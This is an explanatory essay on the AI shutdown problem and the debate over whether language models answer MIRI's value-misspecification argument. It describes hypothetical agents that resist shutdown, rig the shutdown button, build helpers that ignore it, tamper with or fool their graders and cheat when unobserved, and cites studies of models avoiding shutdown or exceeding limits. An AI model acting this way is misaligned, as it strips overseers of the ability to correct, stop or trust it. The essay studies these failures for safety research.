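One reader of Soares's forum post objected that θ rewards inflated expectations of success, because the system gets more for being suspended the better it expects its normal work to go. This is a danger when building such a system, but not an error in the 2015 formula. Suppose the broom's real chance of success is 0.7, and a program calculates θ from whatever estimate the broom holds when somebody presses the button. If the broom could change that estimate to 1, suspension would give it a utility of 1 instead of 0.7, so it would have a reason both to fool itself and to get the button pressed. In the 2015 formula, however, the agent judges each action by the beliefs it holds when choosing. Planning to fool itself later doesn't raise its present estimate above 0.7, so it gains nothing by doing so.

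The formula has a related flaw, which Soares and colleagues found themselves. The agent maximizes its expected score on the assumption that nobody presses the button, so it can raise that score by making sure the button gets pressed whenever things go badly. In their example, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the coin is 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, which makes the expected score given no press 10. The correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well, so it builds the arm.

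A more capable agent might commit itself to causing damage after any disappointment so that people would shut it down. So utility indifference can fail the second condition as well as the third. The 2015 paper suggested that this flaw might be fixable if the agent considered what would happen if it chose differently, without treating an unpressed button as evidence of good luck. The paper described the problem with helpers as harder to fix.

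They also doubted that making a system uncertain about its objective would be enough. A system told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives uncertainty a larger role. In its model, a machine stays under the supervision of an error-prone human only if it represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. But that machine already aims to satisfy the person's real preferences, unlike the one in the opiate example.

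### Comparing only lives of equal length

The fragile balance in Soares's first repair comes partly from assuming that the agent can rank any two outcomes. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposed dropping that assumption. His agents have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. An agent prefers one option if it chooses it every time, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

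In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about paperclips and can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Choice | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because resisting has an expected utility of 1.8 and allowing it has 1.2. Thornley's agent instead compares the two choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, by 1 to 0 for the short life and 3 to 2 for the long one, so the agent allows it even though its goal is completely wrong. Thornley calls this neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another.

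The argument assumes that the agent thinks every length stays possible whichever option it picks, since otherwise it might choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. It also assumes that the agent won't give anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them. Thornley expects competent agents to meet both conditions. The third assumption is that resisting uses resources the agent could have put toward its goal. He thinks this is almost always true, but gives the exception of an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the best site. His remedy is to have several ways of shutting the agent down.

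The ignoring helper is another exception. It succeeds with probability 0.9995, compared with 0.999, no matter how long the broom itself runs, so a neutral broom would still build it. Thornley replies that the easiest way for an agent to get helpers is to copy itself, and that the copies would be neutral too. Training a capable helper that was not neutral would be hard, and people could watch for it. This may well work in practice, but it relies on bad helpers being hard to make. It doesn't give the agent a reason to make good ones, as Soares's third condition requires it to have.

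Neutrality can also lead to bad investments. To let his agents make long-term investments, Thornley has them add up the expected utility for each length of time they might run, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running, and its designers have given both lengths equal weight. Taking the dollar totals 1 + 1 = 2 and investing totals 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. It would invest even with a 99% chance of shutting down first, when the investment is worth three cents on average. Hudson (2026) makes this objection in general terms in *Corrigibility Transformation*, saying that such agents treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

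*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training can produce the random choice Thornley wants. The programs collected coins in small grids, each with a button that delayed shutdown. The reward shrank when a program kept choosing runs of the same length, and the program couldn't remember its earlier choices, so it did best by choosing at random. In grids they hadn't trained on, two versions scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, each out of 1. They were 11% and 18% more useful than programs rewarded only for collecting coins. A language model given similar problems as multiple-choice questions scored 0.96 and 1 on the same two measures.

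Usefulness here means the share of available coins collected in a run of the chosen length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this measure hides a large loss. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run one worth 4, a program that picks between them at random averages 3, while an ordinary one gets 4. If the second coin were worth 100, the random program would average 51 and the ordinary one would get 100. Thornley can answer that agents in the real world are never certain how long they will run, so they would not pick at random. They would still use no resources to keep working longer, even when their operators wanted them to. If a crash counted as shutdown, Russell's milk-fetching robot would take the dangerous road whenever it was slightly quicker, so designers would have to exclude accidents from the definition of shutdown.

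### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson starts from almost any goal and lets the agent refuse shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort disabling the button. Hudson then rewards each action with the score the agent would expect under its old goal if it did refuse, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action and cares about nothing later, so it gains nothing from protecting its future self.

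In the cauldron example, suppose there is an even chance that someone presses the button, that disabling it beforehand lowers the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.998, and that the bonus is 0.01.

| Plan | Score under the old goal | Score under Hudson's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the cauldron, refuse shutdown | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fill the cauldron, accept shutdown | 0.4995 | 1.009 |
| Disable the button first, refuse shutdown | 0.998 | 0.998 |
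| Disable the button first, accept shutdown | 0.998 | 1.008 |

The best plan under the new goal is to do the work and accept shutdown. The method also removes the incentive to build the coin-watching arm. If the agent would refuse a press anyway, the coin is worth 5 points with or without the arm. This is close to the fix suggested in the 2015 paper.

But an agent using the basic version, like one using utility indifference, plans as if shutdown will never happen, so it would choose the helper that ignores shutdown. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse changes to its helpers as well, and subtracts a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain, so it chooses the obedient helper. However, someone has to supply a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to later work. Soares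 and colleagues warned against this kind of penalty in 2015, because a clever agent may find a harmful action that the definition doesn't cover.

The method also assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself, that disabling the button has at least a small downside for the agent, and that the agent predicts well what would happen if it refused. To teach it to predict this, designers have to let refusals succeed during some of its training. In Hudson's grid tests, the transformed goal usually produced the intended response to shutdown signals, while ordinary training almost never did. Three language models also made far fewer attempts to avoid shutdown when their instructions described the transformed goal, though Hudson has not yet trained a language model on it.

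### Ranked objectives, a narrower problem and current models

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five objectives, with deference to people first and the task last. He proves that the combination meets the 2015 requirements, with a bounded chance of failure if the system learns each objective accurately enough. Benavoli and colleagues similarly give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. In both approaches, much of the difficulty becomes getting a machine to learn the higher-ranked objectives correctly.

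Thorstad narrows the problem to agents whose actions would lead to existential catastrophe and whom people have asked to stop, and argues that existing theorems don't show that it would be hard to design such agents to obey. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent with some concern for people would have a reason to obey. This is a fair criticism of arguments that infer catastrophe directly from a theorem, but it doesn't apply to the broom, whose objective gives no weight to what people want.

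Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that current models usually stop when told to, especially when the instructions are clear. However, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied in every setting. Such tests mainly measure Soares's first condition, whether operators can switch the system off, so a model can pass them and still choose a helper that ignores the shutdown button.

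## Whether language models have answered the argument

Mickey writes the broom's objective by hand, but Soares didn't expect anyone to build a real system that way. In the transcript MIRI published, he identified two critical tasks. One is value learning, in which a system learns from data what people want, so that its objective *U* comes to match their values *V*. The other is directing the system's search for good actions toward *U*, so that it pursues what it has learned. Large language models have since learned a great deal about what people want, but researchers disagree about how much of the problem that solves.

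### Understanding and objectives in 2017

A common suggestion was to tell a clever machine in plain English to do what people mean. Soares replied in a footnote that a capable system will learn a lot about human language and wishes because this helps it predict people. But he argued that this knowledge is part of the system's model of the world, and nothing guarantees that any of it will "leak out" and change the objective.

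Errors in a system's beliefs also have different consequences from errors in its objective. Suppose Mickey trains a broom in a workshop where a float rises when the cauldron is full, and the broom learns to value a raised float. If it wrongly believes the well is dry, it fetches no water and scores 0, so it has a reason to correct the belief. If it later uses a stick to lift the float, it scores 1 with an empty cauldron. It has met its objective and is no less capable of achieving it. Soares concluded that false beliefs tend to limit the damage they do, while a wrong objective does not necessarily do so.

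Soares granted that a system might do what people mean because doing so served some other goal. But a more capable system finds more ways to reach that goal, and some of them may not involve doing what people mean.

Soares used human evolution as evidence that training can produce the wrong objective. Natural selection favored brains for genetic fitness alone, yet people came to want love, justice, good food and many other things that correlated with fitness on the ancestral savanna, and they now use birth control even though it reduces their genetic fitness. He expected a similar result from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score, if developers treated the network as a black box. He thought the most important part of alignment was being able to "crack open the hood" and check whether a system's internal targets match the ones its developers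 selected for.

### Barnett's case

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. That autumn Barnett (2023) posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on the discussion site LessWrong, arguing that the model's behavior should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett's claim is about value specification, which means giving a machine a usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. He does not say that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. A system that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, but a function gives an answer that people can see and use.

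He argued that MIRI had treated the lack of such a function as a hard problem in itself. In the talk, Soares called the flood caused by Mickey's incomplete objective "pretty realistic". He also drew separate arrows for learning the objective and for connecting the search to it. In a 2016 paper, he wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Barnett observed that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to ethical questions and usually does what people mean. He said it can state which outcomes are good nearly as well as an average person, and that developers could soon ask a successor to judge outcomes and use its judgments as the missing function. He did not expect near-future AI to "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron or similar tasks. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he left open how hard it would be to make a system pursue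 the function once people had it.

In the comments, Barnett gave better than even odds to a plan to train an agent on a language model's verdicts. The plan assumed a solution to the problem of making the agent pursue those verdicts. A year later, he regretted his careless wording but stood by his main point. He wrote that many theorists around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models mostly don't behave like that.

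The talk partly supports Barnett's reading of history. Soares presented specification as unsolved and said that value learning had no known scalable measure of success. But he also said the search half of his diagram held the "most neglected, tractable, and important safety problems", so he didn't invent his later emphasis on aiming a system to explain GPT-4 away. Language models weaken the claim in his footnote that nobody could express "do what I mean" in code, because a short program can now use a model to infer what someone probably meant. They do less to address his worry that a learned objective may match people's values in training but diverge later.

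### Prediction, preference and robust targets

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into a system's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions. He wrote that he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it made putting them into the system's preferences harder and more dangerous. Barnett answered that he had expressly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language abilities so early.

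Soares replied that the hard part of value specification is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". In his view, it is not enough to know that one should call for help when a woman is in labor and the car has a flat tire. He didn't think ordinary people could name such concepts either, at least not directly or in a form fit for a superintelligent optimizer.

A language model can judge plans accurately and still be unsafe for an agent to optimize against. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model rates plans out of 10 and never gives a sound plan more than 9, but a blind spot makes it give 10 to one plan in every 100,000, and those plans are disastrous. An agent that draws ten plans and carries out the best-rated one will cause a disaster about once in 10,000 tries. An agent that searches a million plans will find about ten disastrous ones, all rated above every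 sound plan, and will pick one of them, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

The researcher Lauro Langosco pointed out that this already happens on a small scale, since developers get gibberish when they optimize too hard against a language model used as the judge in training. Barnett accepts that a human-level specification could fail under extreme optimization, but he expects that many well-aligned systems of roughly human ability would help people deal with that.

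One defender of MIRI compared asking GPT-4 for a verdict to dialing a random number and asking whoever answers what is good. That also takes very little code, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a model can be given the agent's information and used to evaluate far more decisions than people could. They are right that training is easier when judgments are easy to obtain, but this doesn't settle what goals the trained agent will have.

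Soares thought the way to avoid describing goodness in full was probably to have the machine work out what people would value. If this indirect approach works, he wrote, value learning is not all that hard. That is a substantial concession to anyone who thought the main obstacle was the length of the list of human values. But he put choosing a target at less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and thought most of the difficulty lay in aiming a powerful system at any target at all.

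### What the cauldron example meant

Commenters on Barnett's post also disagreed about what a well-behaved broom would prove. One on MIRI's side said the example showed that even small tasks are hard to express as preferences over outcomes that a system could maximize without serious side effects, and that it had nothing to do with a machine misreading the word "fill".

A commenter replied that small tasks don't require maximizing such preferences. Engineers can already connect a language model to a robot and have it obey spoken commands sensibly. The commenter argued that if MIRI's theory implies nobody can train a system to do limited tasks, the theory is wrong somewhere, because people are doing it. The commenter guessed that MIRI would expect these methods to fail once systems make plans too complex for people to supervise.

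Bensinger, who had worked with Soares and Yudkowsky on the cauldron write-ups, said they meant the example as a puzzle for theorists. Although "don't try too hard" sounds simple, nobody had a formula for it. They had not thought it relevant whether a neural network could fill a bucket. Bensinger admitted that MIRI should have said more about inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers intended.

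This defense fits the talk, where Soares limited his claim about resisting shutdown to systems that model their environment well enough. It also weakens the broom example as evidence. If a robot that sensibly fills a bucket doesn't count against the theory, the example shows only what would follow if someone built a powerful maximizer.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In this version, nobody writes the AI's objective. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares training an AI to growing a plant. A gardener can supply water and sunlight without understanding DNA, and engineers know even less about how a model's billions of numbers produce its behavior. The fourth chapter is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4* address why it isn't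 easy to make AIs nice.

Soares gave a new example of the evolution comparison on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that a taste for sugary and fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what people wanted and what had helped them survive grew large when technology gave them new options. He expects something similar to happen to the helpfulness of today's AI.

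GPT-4's good answers are weak evidence against this version of the argument, because it allows for a model that knows exactly what people value but pursues a different goal. Since nobody wrote that goal, the prediction of what will go wrong is vaguer.

Langosco thinks the evolution comparison is weak as a proof but useful for noticing that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, prefers a comparison with selective breeding because a breeder, unlike evolution, plans which traits to select, watches for them and can change course. He thinks that if careful people kept breeding humans for friendliness, the humans might stay friendly until their abilities were well beyond those of people today. Breeding is a better model of how companies train AI, although breeders too can select only for what they can observe.

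Barnett later co-wrote a critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among responses to the book. The dispute depends mostly on whether developers can turn a model's understanding into motivation, whether training shapes values as reliably as beliefs, and whether methods that work now will still work on more capable models.

### Turning understanding into motivation

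In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, raised a difference between evolution and AI training. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it. A model trained on human writing has concepts such as goodness before its developers start shaping its behavior, so those concepts could become motives.

One commenter on Barnett's post put a similar idea in terms of information, arguing that the relevant measure is how much one must add to a system's model of the world to pick out a goal. Human values might take an enormous description from scratch, but only a short one if the system already has a concept of them that the description can refer to.

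But "what my graders will approve of" is also a short description. The two goals agree whenever the graders judge correctly, so most training examples fit both. Soares recalled a test Yudkowsky had described, in which an AI makes something that only looks good to people. If they rate it highly, the AI learns that its training rewards approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, distinguished three goals that a model's verdicts might instill in an agent: to get high ratings, to do what the judge would rate highly when working normally, or to do what is actually good for people. The first goal gives the agent a reason to tamper with the judge. The second rules out tampering, but the agent could still use harmful text that fools a judge that is working normally.

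Carlsmith cited interpretable features inside models, and the models' ability to track human notions of good and bad, as evidence that human concepts do shape their behavior. He also quoted a model's reasoning from a 2025 study involving OpenAI. The model considered cheating on a task, repeated odd phrases about "illusions" and expressed worry about "watchers". He thought it reasonable to see an alien mind there, but he wasn't sure how to interpret the passage. A single transcript or a well-behaved answer is only weak evidence about a model's motives.

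Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by finding the model's internal representation of what people want, changing it, and checking whether the model's choices change with it. The experiment would have to include cases where doing good and winning approval conflict. Vojta Kovarik, who mostly sides with MIRI, suggested a cruder test. He accepts that current models care about human preferences, but doubts that they do so robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, make a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules.

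### Shaping values as reliably as beliefs

Defenders of MIRI say that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against unwanted values. Suppose developers train an AI to make diamonds, but it wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds now will help it calculate digits later, it will make them just as well as an AI that wants diamonds, and training will reward both equally.

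A commenter called 1a3orn objected that training corrects whatever its designers choose to penalize. If half the examples test conduct, training penalizes bad conduct as much as factual mistakes. The feedback also becomes finer over time, so if a model learns never to lie, training will correct it again with cases where lying is right.

This is a good answer for conduct that graders can recognize, but it doesn't distinguish between two motives that produce the same conduct. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, which may make some motives more likely than others, but the simplest motive that fits the training isn't necessarily the intended one. Bensinger added that nobody can safely provide realistic examples of a superintelligence deciding whether to destroy the world.

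The recent evidence is mixed. *AgentAbstain* found that models are better at acting than at holding back. This is consistent with training that builds competence faster than restraint, though oversights could also explain it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular purpose, can also unintentionally make it misaligned. But the fall in improper actions that OpenAI reported suggests that deliberate correction helps.

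Another commenter bet that as a model's inputs become less like its training data, its abilities will break down faster than its alignment. A model too confused to behave well would then also be too confused to do much harm. Soares's argument about the two kinds of error suggests the opposite risk, that a system stays competent while its goals go wrong. Researchers could test the prediction by training a model on facts and conduct, testing it on both with inputs steadily less like the training data, and comparing how fast each score falls. If good conduct lasted as long as competence, that would be strong evidence against Soares's view.

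### Surviving greater capability

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that today's models are harmless because they are not yet the human-like kind of mind the theory is about. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen describes moving toward this view. He used to think that small amounts of fine-tuning would keep a language model close to a safe simulator of text, but now believes he relied too much on the leading technology of the moment.

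Carlsmith objects to counting only the failures. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved strangely. By the same logic, he says, they should become less worried when later assistants behave well. He is right that evidence must be able to lower concern as well as raise it. How much their good behavior should count depends on how similar those assistants are to the systems people fear, and the comparison becomes more informative with each more capable generation.

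Carlsmith also argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that strange motives need not cause a catastrophe. An image classifier may label a gorilla a school bus if someone alters the picture in the right way, yet still work well on ordinary photographs. Likewise, an AI with alien motives could follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Its strange motives could cause a catastrophe only if they affected its behavior on those inputs and led it to seek power.

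That reply is less comforting if the AI is searching for extreme plans, because the search can lead it to inputs where its motives go wrong. Carlsmith answers that people don't need to build systems whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. He would rather have AI that follows instructions safely and helps people handle later, more capable systems. Whether developers keep to such designs will depend partly on commercial incentives, since companies can sell agents that pursue long projects with little supervision.

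The break-ins by Anthropic's models show that agents can exceed their limits, but not whether the problem grows with capability. Developers could test this by giving successive models tasks that are too complex for an ordinary grader to check but whose correct answers the experimenters know, and recording how often each model cheats or exceeds its instructions. A steady or falling rate over several large gains in capability would support Barnett and Carlsmith, and a rising rate despite better training would support Soares. The results would mean less if the models could tell they were being tested, since a model with bad goals would then have a reason to behave well. In that case, researchers would need the kind of internal inspection that Soares asked for in 2017.
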